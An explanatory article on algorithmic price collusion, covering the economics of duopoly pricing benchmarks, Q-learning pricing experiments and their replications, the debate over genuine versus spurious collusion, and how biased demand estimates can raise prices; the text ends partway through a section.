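# Collusion between pricing algorithms, and what inspecting each algorithm can reveal

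## What does it mean for pricing algorithms to collude?

Pricing algorithms are programs that set or recommend a seller's prices using data such as costs, past sales and rivals' prices. Airlines and hotels have used them for decades, and online marketplaces have since made them available to small shops. Economists and competition authorities use the term "algorithmic collusion" when such programs keep competing sellers' prices above the level that competition would produce.

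Collusion between pricing algorithms can be an ordinary conspiracy, in which people agree on a price and use software to carry out the plan. Around 2015, economists began to discuss a stranger possibility. Two sellers who have never been in contact each buy a program and tell it to earn as much as it can. The programs try out prices, adjust, and settle well above the competitive level. Nobody agreed to anything, and an inspector who opened either program would find an instruction to maximise profit, which is also a competitive firm's goal. Whether the inspector could learn anything about the price the two programs produce together depends first on what collusion is, which a small worked example can help clarify.

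### Two sellers, two benchmark prices

Two firms sell similar but not identical goods, round after round. In each round both set a price at the same moment, knowing what each charged before. Each buyer then takes one good, the other, or neither. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran their experiments on learning software in a market of this kind, and many later researchers have reused it. Its demand formula is the one economists call logit. As *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) sets it out, the share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

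q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and a = 2 is the quality of each good. The "outside good", with a₀ = 0, represents buying nothing. μ = 0.25 measures how different the goods seem to buyers; as it shrinks towards zero, the cheaper seller takes the whole market. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so seller 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁ per round.

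A seller acting alone does best when its markup over cost equals μ/(1 − q₁). Solving that condition for both sellers at once gives the competitive (Bertrand-Nash) price of 1.4729, at which neither seller can gain in a single round by changing only its own price. Two sellers who set prices as one firm would raise their markup to μ/(1 − q₁ − q₂), because they lose nothing when a buyer switches from one of their goods to the other. This gives the monopoly price of 1.9250, which maximises their combined profit. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) reports the same two prices for these parameters. Any price above 1.4729 is supracompetitive, however it came about.

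| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Share of buyers | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.4729 | 1.4729 | 0.471 | 0.2229 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.9250 | 1.9250 | 0.365 | 0.3375 |
| Undercutting a rival at the monopoly price | 1.6617 | 1.9250 | 0.622 | 0.4117 |
| Staying at the monopoly price while the rival undercuts | 1.9250 | 1.6617 | 0.217 | 0.2008 |

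Buyers are worse off in the second row than in the first. The share who buy something falls from 94% at the competitive price to 73% at the monopoly price. By the standard measure of consumer surplus for this demand model, buyers as a group lose about 0.39 per round, while the two sellers together gain only 0.23. The rest goes to no one, because some people who would have bought at 1.47 buy nothing at the higher price.

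Researchers usually report where a market lies between the two benchmarks as a profit gain:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is average profit per seller, πN is profit at the competitive price and πM is profit at the monopoly price. A Δ of 0 means competition and a Δ of 1 means full monopoly profit. The measure runs ahead of the price. If both sellers charge 1.70, about halfway between the benchmarks, Δ is already 0.71, since profit changes little as prices near the monopoly level. A profit gain of 0.7 therefore does not mean a price 70% of the way up.

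### Why neither seller cuts its price

When both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.9250, each can earn more in that round by undercutting the other. The most profitable cut is to 1.6617, which raises the seller's profit from 0.3375 to 0.4117 if its rival's price stays the same. The sellers therefore could not sustain the monopoly price if the market ran for only one round.

When sellers set prices repeatedly, a price cut now can reduce their later profits. A policy is the rule by which an algorithm (or a person) picks a price from what it has observed. Suppose both sellers follow the policy economists call a grim trigger, which charges the monopoly price until either seller cuts its price, and the competitive price forever after. A seller who cuts now gains an extra 0.0742 once, but from the next round on earns 0.2229 instead of 0.3375, a loss of 0.1146 every round.

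How those compare depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of profit earned a round later. The stream of future losses is worth 0.1146 × δ/(1 − δ) today. Cutting fails to pay once that is at least as large as the gain:

δ ≥ 0.0742 / (0.0742 + 0.1146) ≈ 0.39

Calvano and colleagues likewise put the threshold for this market at about 40%.

This threshold is low. A firm that reprices daily and discounts the future at 10% a year has a δ of about 0.9997 per round. Much milder punishments would also sustain the monopoly price. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) describes a policy that punishes for one round only. It sets the high price if both sellers charged the same price last round, whether high or low, and the low price if they differed. With the figures above, a seller that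 cuts its price gains 0.0742 now and loses 0.1146 in the next round only, so the policy sustains the monopoly price for any δ above about 0.65.

Impatience is therefore unlikely to stop sellers with fast software from colluding. The economist Hal Varian pointed out in 2000 that programs might match a price cut before any buyer could profit from it, in which case cheating would gain nothing. But the calculation shows only that high prices can last once both sellers have the right policies, not how they would come to have them. Two sellers who always charge 1.4729 are also each doing the best they can against the other, whatever δ is. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) suggest in a policy article, *Algorithmic Collusion*, that the usual obstacle is this coordination problem, especially among sellers who differ and do not talk, and that quicker punishment may do little to remove it.

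### When is a high price collusion?

Harrington, an economist at the Wharton School, distinguishes collusion from the prices it leads to. Firms might, for example, lobby a government for a legal price floor and then charge prices above the competitive level without colluding. He defines collusion by the presence of a reward-punishment scheme, in which rivals respond to a price cut with lower prices and to restraint with continued high prices, so that cutting prices is unprofitable. Harrington compares the scheme to a contract that no court enforces. The punishment has to be severe enough to deter price cuts, and each firm has to find it worthwhile to carry out.

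Such a scheme is explicit collusion if the sellers have agreed to it, and tacit collusion if they have no agreement and each keeps its price high only because it expects the others to punish a cut. The arithmetic in the last few paragraphs is the same in both cases, and buyers pay the same prices. But how the sellers arrived at those prices matters a great deal to courts, because competition law mostly forbids agreements, not high prices themselves.

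Distinguishing collusion from high prices matters in practice because software can produce high prices with no scheme behind them. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) simulated pairs of sellers who estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore what the rival charges. Some pairs ended near the competitive price, some near the monopoly price and some in between. These sellers have no rule for responding to a rival's price cut, so no threat sustained the high prices, which came from mistaken estimates of demand. Wu and Zeevi also find that sellers who take rivals' prices into account earn more. Calvano and colleagues argue that a firm would probably soon drop a program that grossly failed to optimise, but may keep one for years if it charges high prices because they are its best response to the rival's policy.

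It is hard to tell the two apart from market data. When a reward-punishment scheme works well, no seller cuts its price, so none is punished, and the price record shows two sellers charging a high price month after month. Banerjee therefore treats a high average price as only half the evidence. A simulation can supply the other half by forcing one seller's price down for a few rounds to see whether the other seller follows. In a real market, the closest substitute is often guesswork about motives. According to Harrington, courts are cautious because they cannot observe what managers are thinking, so they look for communication instead. With a pricing algorithm, someone can, at least in principle, read the program itself.

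### Fixed rules, shared software and software that learns

Inspecting a pricing algorithm reveals different things depending on the kind of software. The simplest programs follow a fixed rule that a person wrote, such as "match the cheapest rival, but never go below cost plus 10%". A programmer can deliberately write a punishment into a fixed rule, but then a person has made the strategic choice and the instruction is there in the code. Sellers can also use fixed rules to carry out a deal made outside the software. *AI and collusion* (2026), a statement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes two online poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used their pricing software to implement the agreement.

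Shared software raises a different worry, which is that a supplier providing prices to several competitors may end up managing them as a group. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. According to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), the French and German authorities distinguish between rivals who share a method of calculating prices and rivals whose confidential data are pooled, though a single product may involve both. A supplier that optimises separately for each client does not necessarily restrict competition.

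An inspector needs to distinguish two parts of a learning algorithm. Its policy sets the current price, and its learning rule changes the policy with experience. The firm chooses the algorithm's goal and type but not its policy, which the firm's staff may be unable to predict or even explain afterwards. To improve, the algorithm needs some rounds of exploration, in which it tries prices that do not currently look best. Its rival is doing the same, so each is learning about a market that the other keeps changing.

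Nobody has a good count of how many firms use each kind. Firms do not publicly report whether they use AI to set prices, so Adams, Liu and Miller, in a January 2026 Kansas City Fed bulletin, infer it from job advertisements. They find that larger firms are much more likely to use it. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* also uses job advertisements, and finds that AI-related posts rose from 0.12% of all US pricing jobs in 2010 to 3% in 2025.

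Surveys of pricing more broadly find higher numbers. The Bank of England's *This time it's personal* uses a survey of more than 1,600 British firms over the three months to January 2026. In that survey, 21% of consumer-sector firms said they used prices that respond to market conditions, and firms expected the share to reach 31% within a year, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England Examines How Global Financial and Lending Strategies Impact UK* (2026). Much of this pricing could rely on quite simple software. In 2024, the Italian competition authority examined flights between the mainland and Sicily and Sardinia and found that most airline pricing tools still ran on rules and human control. So although automated pricing is common, pricing by programs that learn is probably much rarer.

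### Harm that nobody need intend

Harrington imagines two managers in an online market, each unhappy with thin profits. Each adopts a learning program without understanding how it works or knowing that the other has done the same. Profits dip a little at first, but then prices and profits start to rise, and each manager independently and sensibly decides to keep the software. Calvano and colleagues write that people who collude tacitly must know what they are doing, while collusion between algorithms may be a wholly unintended result of learning.

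The programs have no more information about the harm to buyers than the managers do. A simple learning program stores estimates of how much profit each price brings in each situation. Those estimates include neither the 0.39 per round that buyers lose nor the competitive price, which is needed to measure that loss.

Whether a program colludes also depends on the program it is paired with. If Harrington's one-round punisher faces a rival that always charges 1.4729, it alternates between 1.9250 and 1.4729 forever and earns about 0.17 per round, less than it would under plain competition. If the same program faces a copy of itself and both start from the high price, they charge the monopoly price indefinitely.

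It is still unclear whether learning algorithms collude on prices in real markets. Harrington assumed that learning programs can arrive at collusive policies, and left open how easily they would do so in markets as complicated as real ones. The OECD still describes the risk as hypothetical and reports that many authorities find it hard to judge because they lack cases. Firms and other interested parties told Japan's competition authority that parallel pricing by separate algorithms was "somewhat unrealistic", because companies differ in their data, their culture and the way their software learns. Theory cannot settle the question because it allows prices to stabilize at either the competitive or the monopoly level. To find out which level learning programs reach, economists had to build some and let them compete.

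## How do simple learning algorithms reach high prices without communicating?

Most of the early experiments on learning sellers used Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in his 1989 doctoral thesis. Real firms probably use something more elaborate, and Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, thinks it unlikely that anyone sets prices with Q-learning alone. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning because it is popular among computer scientists and has only a few settings, each with a clear economic meaning. A person can also follow every step by hand.

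### The table and how it changes

A Q-learning seller keeps a table of profit estimates. In the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, each row stands for a situation, meaning the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the last round, and each column stands for a price the seller could charge now. Sellers choose from 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 (a little below the competitive price) to 1.97 (a little above the monopoly price), so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the total discounted profit from charging p in situation s and then charging whatever price looks best in each later round.

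At the start the estimates are crude. Calvano and colleagues fill the table with what each price would earn if the rival picked prices at random forever. After each round the algorithm then corrects a single entry, the one for the situation it was in and the price it charged. Calvano and colleagues give the rule as

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit the seller has just earned, s′ is the new situation, and "max" is the largest entry in the row for s′. The discount factor δ is 0.95. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence.

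Suppose α is 0.15, both sellers charged 1.78 last round, and the table still holds its starting values. The algorithm now tries 1.62 while its rival stays at 1.78.

- The old entry for charging 1.62 is 6.244.
- The round brings a profit of 0.354.
- The new situation is (1.62, 1.78), and the largest entry in that row is 6.278.
- The bracket comes to 0.354 + 0.95 × 6.278 = 6.318.
- The new entry is 0.85 × 6.244 + 0.15 × 6.318 = 6.255.

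The other 3,374 entries stay as they were.

The entry went up because undercutting a rival at 1.78 earned more than the starting guess. But most of the bracket is its second term, the value of the situation the price cut leads to, which is how a rival's reaction affects the table. If the rival usually answers a price of 1.62 by dropping to 1.54, rounds that start from (1.62, 1.78) will earn little. The entries in that row will fall, and the next time the algorithm tries the same cut, they will lower the entry for the cut as well.

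Two sellers who stay at 1.78 each earn 0.322 per round, which is worth 6.446 in total at this discount factor. Cutting to 1.62 adds about 0.031 for one round. The cut therefore looks like a mistake once the estimated value of the situation it leads to is about 0.033 below 6.446, a difference of half a percent. An algorithm can learn to avoid price cuts even though its table contains only profit estimates, with no entry for a threat or an understanding with the other seller.

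To explore, the algorithm picks one of the 15 prices at random in each round with probability e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds played so far. Otherwise it charges the price with the largest entry in the current row. Calvano and colleagues looked most closely at β = 0.000004. With that value, the share of random choices starts at 100% and falls to 67% after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

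### Why two learners have no guarantee

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner in a stable environment will eventually find the best policy, under mild conditions on the learning rate and exploration. A seller whose rival follows a fixed rule faces such an environment. The rival's reaction to a price of 1.62, for example, never changes, so with enough trials the seller's estimates approach the true values.

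The proof fails once the rival is learning too. Klein describes this as a moving-target problem. In the example above, the right value for a cut to 1.62 depends on how the rival will respond. That response depends on the rival's table, which keeps changing as the rival learns from the first seller's experiments. An estimate that was accurate 50,000 rounds ago may now be badly wrong. Q-learning does not account for this, because it treats the rival's last price like any other fact about the situation. Exploration makes the problem worse, because each seller's random prices add noise to the other's data. There is no guarantee that two such algorithms will settle down, or that their strategies will be best responses to each other if they do, so economists have to simulate the market to find out.

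In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated Q-learning firms that choose how much to produce and leave the price to the market. The price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 4 to make. Two competing firms would produce a total of 24 units and sell at 16, while a monopolist would produce 18 and sell at 22. At a learning rate of 0.5, two Q-learning firms produced a total of 20.8 units on average after a million rounds. Six firms produced 22.6, although competition among six would have led to about 31.

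These firms had no memory of earlier rounds, so no threat of punishment was holding output down. In *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality* (2011), a thesis that reprints the study, Waltman explains the low output using a simplified version with two firms and two output levels. When both firms produce little and sell at a high price, an experiment by one of them can be enough to end the arrangement, whereas leaving competitive output usually requires both to experiment in the same round. This would favour competition if firms experimented equally often in both situations, but in this version of Q-learning a firm experiments less often the worse the alternative looks. At high prices the alternative looks very bad, because a firm's estimate for high output comes mainly from rounds when both firms chose it. One experiment at high prices is therefore rarer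 than two simultaneous experiments at competitive prices, and the firms spend nearly all their time at high prices.

Calvano and colleagues suspect that results like this reflect a failure to learn rather than collusion. They meant their own experiment to reveal both the prices and the policies that produced them.

### What happened in the 2020 experiment

The market was the one in the worked example of the previous section, with two identical sellers who remember one round. Calvano and colleagues took 100 values of α between 0.025 and 0.25 and 100 values of β up to 0.00002, and ran 1,000 sessions for every combination. They counted a session as stable once the best-looking price in each of the 225 situations had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row, for both algorithms. Nearly all sessions reached that point, typically after somewhere between 400,000 and several million rounds. (Whether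 faster algorithms behave in the same way is a separate matter.)

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% in all of these settings. None came close to competition, so the high prices were not the result of happening to choose one particular combination of parameters.

In the researchers' "representative experiment", with α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, the profit gain averaged 85%. When both sellers settled on the same price, that price was most often 1.78, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

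Sessions ended quite differently, even though the two algorithms started out identical. Each seller settled on a constant price in 64% of sessions, but both charged the same price in only 28%. Another 24% alternated between two sets of prices, and 12% went through longer cycles, with a somewhat lower profit gain of 79%. Since the programs and the market were the same every time, these differences must come from the random starting prices and random exploration.

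Calvano and colleagues could see both algorithms' tables, so they could also check how well the algorithms had learned. They held one seller's final policy fixed and calculated the true value of every price for the other. In about half the sessions, each policy was a best response to the other at the prices the pair actually charged. On average, an algorithm missed out on only 0.2% of the profit it could have made, which is unlikely to make a firm replace it. Part of that loss arose because the ideal price often fell between two of the 15 available.

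The policies did worse in situations that the pair never reached in normal play. The average loss there was just under 2%, and very few pairs had policies that were best responses in every situation. This matters for collusion because any punishment would take place in those unreached situations.

### Forcing one seller to cut its price

Calvano and colleagues tested whether undercutting would be profitable. Once prices had settled, they overrode one algorithm for a single round, making it charge the price that would maximize that round's profit if its rival kept its price the same. Both algorithms then returned to their learned policies.

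When two sellers have settled at 1.78, forcing one to cut its price to 1.62 raises its profit that round from 0.322 to 0.354. In the next round the rival drops its price by 13% on average, to about 1.54. The first seller, which now sets its own price again, also goes lower, to about 1.56. At those prices it earns roughly 0.25, so it loses more than twice as much in one round of the price war as it gained from the cut. Prices then rise again, and in most cases they reach their old level after five to seven rounds. Across all starting prices, the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average.

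In the second round, the first seller lowers its price further. Its only inputs are its own price of 1.62 and its rival's 1.78, and it would have no reason to go lower if it expected the rival to stay at 1.78. Calvano and colleagues infer from this that the algorithm anticipates the punishment.

Calvano and colleagues argue that the algorithms punish price cuts rather than mechanically returning to their earlier prices. The best evidence comes from small cuts. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers charged about 1.55 in the next round, far below the cut that triggered the response. This overshooting, as the researchers call it, would be hard to explain if prices were only returning to their earlier level. The rival's response was also about the same size whether the cut was large or small.

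None of the pairs learned a grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues think this is because each algorithm keeps charging random prices during training, which would soon set off a grim trigger and leave both sellers stuck at low prices for a long time. A punishment that ends after a few rounds can survive this randomness. They also found that harsher punishments went with higher profits across the settings of α and β, with a correlation of 0.76. Otherwise, they had little success describing the learned policies, which varied widely from session to session.

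A recent replication makes the forced-cut test look less conclusive. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market and found the same pattern. The one-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, and prices returned to their old level or cycle in 98%. But they then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which can only help the rival, and in 960 of the pairs the rival's price dropped, to about 1.51 on average. This does not rule out a punishment scheme, which could in principle react to any departure from the usual price, but punishing increases as hard as cuts would be a strange way to discourage cuts. In nine pairs out of ten, every possible combination of past prices also eventually led back to the same long-run prices, so the recovery would have followed any disturbance.

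Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed the most profitable way to deviate from the learned policy against each fixed rival, allowing any sequence of prices instead of a single cut. These deviations raised profits by 17.5% on average. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.2% shortfall in the 2020 experiment, whose figures they say they do not dispute. They trained nearly all their pairs for a fixed two million rounds, restarting from random prices every 10,000 rounds, while Calvano and colleagues ran each session until it was stable. This difference could explain some of the gap. Either way, the forced-cut test shows only that the most tempting one-round cut does not raise profits, not whether a cleverer deviation would. Economists still disagree about whether threats or errors in learning keep prices high.

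### Taking away memory and foresight

If the threat of punishment keeps prices high, algorithms that cannot punish, or that give no weight to future profits, should compete. Calvano and colleagues tested both cases.

They first lowered δ so that the algorithms gave future profits less weight. The profit gain fell steadily, from over 80% to 16% at δ = 0.35, just below the grim-trigger threshold of about 0.39. The 16% overstates the effect, because the exact competitive price is not among the 15 available, and rounding up to the next one would alone produce a gain of nearly 12%. As δ fell further, the gain rose again slightly, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of the update formula, where a lower δ also gives new profits more weight relative to old estimates.

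They then removed the algorithms' memory of past prices, so neither could respond to a price cut. The profit gain was again small, only a little more than the rounding of prices would explain.

Both results favour the punishment explanation, but the second seems to contradict Waltman and Kaymak, whose firms kept prices high without memory. The most likely reason is that the algorithms experiment differently. Waltman's account works only if firms experiment less when the alternative looks worse. In the 2020 experiment, the chance of a random price depends only on the number of rounds played. When Waltman tried a constant chance of experimenting in the two-output version, the firms mostly ended up at the competitive level. So the programmer's choice of how firms experiment, though apparently minor, may determine whether sellers without memory compete.

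### More sellers, unequal costs and changing markets

Calvano and colleagues next changed the market while keeping α and β at their representative values.

| Change to the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None (two identical sellers) | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
| One seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
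| Demand varies at random, smaller swings | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, larger swings | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

More sellers make collusion harder, as theory predicts, but part of the drop in profit gain comes from poorer learning. The table has about 50,000 entries with three sellers and over 750,000 with four, but the amount of exploration stayed the same. When three sellers explored more, with a lower learning rate to match, the profit gain rose back to nearly 75%. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was rare among three sellers and almost unheard of among four, although in some later experiments groups of people did about as well as the algorithms.

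The algorithms coped surprisingly well with unequal costs, which are supposed to be a serious obstacle because the sellers have to coordinate on how to split the profit as well as on how high to set prices. Maximising their combined profit would require the high-cost seller to give up market share, possibly so much that it would earn less than under competition, and the low-cost seller cannot pay it to accept this. The algorithms instead settled on prices that gave the high-cost seller a disproportionate share of the gains. Calvano and colleagues conclude that coordination was no harder than with equal costs, but that the sellers coordinated on a less profitable outcome.

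In the runs with random demand, the algorithms had to set their prices before learning whether demand was high, normal or low. This weakened collusion only modestly. Entry and exit weakened it much more, even though the extra seller stayed in or out for at least 1,000 rounds at a time on average. Fewer than 10% of sessions ended with both sides playing best responses, punishments were mild, and a price cut was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. Profits still remained well above the competitive level. The market with entry and exit is probably the most realistic one in the table, but it also provides the weakest evidence of a working punishment scheme.

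Calvano and colleagues made these changes one at a time, and they list several that they did not try. The most important may be lasting changes in a single firm's costs. A rival that cuts its price may be cheating, or its costs may have fallen, and a seller that cannot tell which does not know whether to punish it. All the main runs also paired two algorithms of the same kind, which probably makes coordination easier.

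### Sellers who take turns

Klein instead has two sellers of an identical product take turns setting prices in his simulations, because he considers it very unlikely that competing programs would update their prices at exactly the same moment. Each price stands for two rounds, and each algorithm responds only to its rival's current price. Calvano and colleagues object that software can reprice very quickly, and that having to keep a price for a while may itself help sellers coordinate. Comparing the two designs is therefore a useful way to check whether a result depends on the timing.

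When sellers had seven prices to choose from, 667 of Klein's 1,000 runs ended with profits above the competitive level and each seller's policy a best response to the other's. In 241 of those 667 runs, the sellers reached the full monopoly profit. When Klein repeated the forced-cut test on these 241, the cut set off a downward price spiral that cost the seller more than it had gained, and after a few rounds the price jumped back to the monopoly level.

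With 25 prices, almost no runs ended in mutual best responses, and prices no longer stayed constant. The sellers undercut each other in small steps until one of them raised its price sharply and the undercutting began again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle and have often seen it at petrol stations. The same seller always made the costly increase, while the other took most of the profit. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the seller that made the increases could have earned more with a different policy.

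Ballestero (2026) studied fluctuating costs with sellers who take turns, as Klein's do. Profits again stayed above the competitive level, but coordination became harder as costs fluctuated more.

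## Can prices stay high without any threat of punishment?

Most of the sellers in these experiments could remember a rival's last price and respond to it, so punishment was at least possible. Waltman and Kaymak's firms had no memory but still kept output low and prices high. Other researchers have since found high prices among sellers that learn badly, estimate demand wrongly, or face a rival with a fixed pricing rule.

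Whether such prices would last depends on whether one of the sellers could earn more by switching to a different program. A switch that raises a seller's profit in the first week may not raise it over a year, because the rival's program may adapt.

### Learners that experiment too little

In 2020, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin simulated algorithms that stored too little about the past to make threats but still reached high prices. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), this happened only when the algorithms had little ability to explore. The same algorithms competed when they had full computing capacity. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov later supported the finding with theory in *Collusion by mistake*.

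Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how two learners can get stuck in this way. In their simplest pricing example, two sellers of the same product have no costs and can charge either 2 or 0.50. Buyers take 3 − p units in total at the lower price p, and the sellers share the sales equally if their prices match. Each seller's profit is then:

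| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Charging 0.50 earns more whatever the rival does. A Q-learning seller without memory keeps two estimates here, one for each price, and each round it updates only the estimate for the price it charged.

Suppose both sellers charge 2 and estimate that this price earns 1. Occasionally one of them tries 0.50 at random, earns 1.25, and raises its estimate for 0.50. Once that estimate passes 1, the seller switches to 0.50. Its rival then earns nothing at 2 and soon switches too. With both at 0.50, each earns 0.625, and the estimates for 0.50 fall. The estimates for 2 hardly change, because the sellers now charge 2 only in rare experiments. Those estimates still mostly reflect rounds in which both sellers charged 2, and the estimates for 0.50 soon fall below them. Both sellers then return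 to 2, and the cycle repeats.

The programs experiment independently, but each seller's profit depends on both prices, so their estimates of what each price earns move together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Each seller mostly learns what a price earns when its rival charges the same price.

They analyse the cycle in most detail in a game with the same structure. Two players each decide whether to put $2 into a pool, which is multiplied by g and then split equally between them. At g = 1.8, each dollar invested returns only 90 cents to the player who put it in, so keeping the money is always better. Yet two learners can end up investing more than half the time unless they choose at random in at least a fraction 1 − √((2 − g)/g) of rounds, which is 67% at g = 1.8. Researchers normally set this fraction at 10% or less. The proof assumes that both players start with the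 same estimates, but simulations without that assumption give similar results.

Sellers can bring prices down by experimenting more, or by updating their estimates for all prices in every round, working out what each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. With the second method, when both sellers charge 0.50, the estimate for 2 falls towards zero, so they have no reason to return to the higher price. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had already found that updating every estimate led to lower prices in simulations with 100 possible prices. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that sellers who update every estimate at the same speed, and experiment only a little, reach a competitive price in that market. This method requires a seller to know how many customers it would have had at prices it did not charge.

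A seller caught in the two-price cycle would not gain in the long run by switching to this better learner, because it would settle on 0.50, its rival would follow, and both would earn 0.625. But a program that undercut only occasionally could earn more. Suppose the rival has stopped experimenting, charges 2, and estimates that 0.50 would earn 0.625. A seller that charges 0.50 in one round out of four then averages 1.06 instead of 1. The rival's average at 2 drops to 0.75, which is still above 0.625, so the rival keeps charging 2 as long as it updates its estimates slowly.

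### Genuine and spurious collusion

Banchio and Mantegazza consider coupling a form of collusion, partly because someone who saw only the results could not distinguish it from a punishment scheme that works imperfectly. Calvano and colleagues disagree in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023). They acknowledge that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design, but they call this spurious collusion. They define collusion as genuine when the algorithms have learned collusive strategies, and argue that the amount and kind of exploration affect which of the two occurs.

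The argument began as a reply to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. Their sellers always charged the price with the highest estimate, so they tried another price only after the estimate for the current one had dropped. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) call this mechanical exploration and argue that algorithms that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. Random exploration cannot fully explain the difference, because Banchio and Mantegazza's sellers also explore at random. But those sellers have no memory, so they could not have learned to punish even if punishing would have helped them.

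Researchers can test this by making collusion impossible and seeing whether prices fall. In the 2020 Q-learning experiment, removing the algorithms' memory lowered profits almost to the competitive level, so coupling probably explains little of the original result.

Forcing one seller to cut its price is a weaker test. Lambin argues in a conference abstract that the apparent punishments are spurious too, and that prices rise because the algorithms are learning at the same time. In the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, rivals also cut their prices after a forced increase, which gives this view some support.

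A third test is whether a price cut would be profitable. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, applied it to a more modern kind of learning algorithm. In 36% of simulations, the rival's learned punishment made a one-period cut unprofitable. Where high prices were not supported by such punishment, a cut was profitable, but the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. A firm would hardly notice a gain that small, so high prices could last about as long without the threat of punishment as with it.

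### Leaving rivals out of the demand estimate

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, doubt that results about Q-learning apply to the pricing software that firms use. Many firms use a simpler method. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, charge the price that looks most profitable, and repeat as new data arrive. Firms often leave rivals' prices out of the curve, because those prices are hard to collect or because a model without them is easier to estimate.

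To see why this matters, take two sellers with no costs, whose sales each round are

sales = 1 − own price + ½ × rival's price

The competitive price in this market is 0.667 and the monopoly price is 1. Suppose the two sellers' prices have tended to rise and fall together. When a seller charges 0.10 more, it loses 0.10 in sales because of its own price but gains back 0.05 because its rival is also charging 0.10 more, so its records show a loss of only 0.05. A seller that looks only at those records will conclude that buyers are half as sensitive to price as they are, and will charge too much. Statisticians call this estimation error omitted-variable bias.

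How far prices rise depends on how closely they move together. Let r be the average change in the rival's price when a seller's own price goes up by 1. If r is the same for both sellers, prices settle where

price = 1 / (1.5 − 0.5r)

This gives the competitive price when r = 0, 0.80 when r = 0.5, and the monopoly price when r = 1. At r = 1, the wrong demand curve also fits each seller's data as well as the right one would, so the seller could not detect the mistake from those data.

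In 2015, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt found that prices set by sellers of this kind could settle below, at or above the competitive level, depending on how the sellers started. Baek and colleagues explain that the 2015 study showed this by constructing, for each target price, a three-round history that would keep the sellers at that price. This method shows which prices can persist, but not which ones sellers are likely to reach.

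### Experiments that move in step

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found that prices can become correlated without anyone planning it. Their sellers use a bandit algorithm, which estimates the profit from each available price without a demand curve. The version they studied, UCB (upper confidence bound), makes no random choices. It adds a bonus to the average profit of prices it has rarely tried, then charges the price with the highest total.

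Baek and colleagues explain that when two sellers run this algorithm in a market without noise, their internal records are identical after two rounds, so they charge the same price from the third round on. They therefore compare only outcomes in which their prices are equal. Among those, the monopoly price earns the most, and neither seller learns that undercutting the other would be more profitable.

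This result depends on fairly special conditions. Random variation in profits makes the two sellers' records diverge, and Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, note that this variation must be small for the result to hold. They also proved that some common bandit algorithms that randomize their choices reach the competitive price. A seller could therefore leave the high-price outcome by adding some randomness to its own program, and would gain from undercutting its rival until the rival adapted.

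### Correlation that develops by itself

Baek and colleagues show that sellers who fit demand curves do not need this synchronisation. In their model, each seller first charges random prices around some average, independently of the others. It then stops experimenting and, in every round, fits a demand line to its whole history and charges the price that maximises predicted profit.

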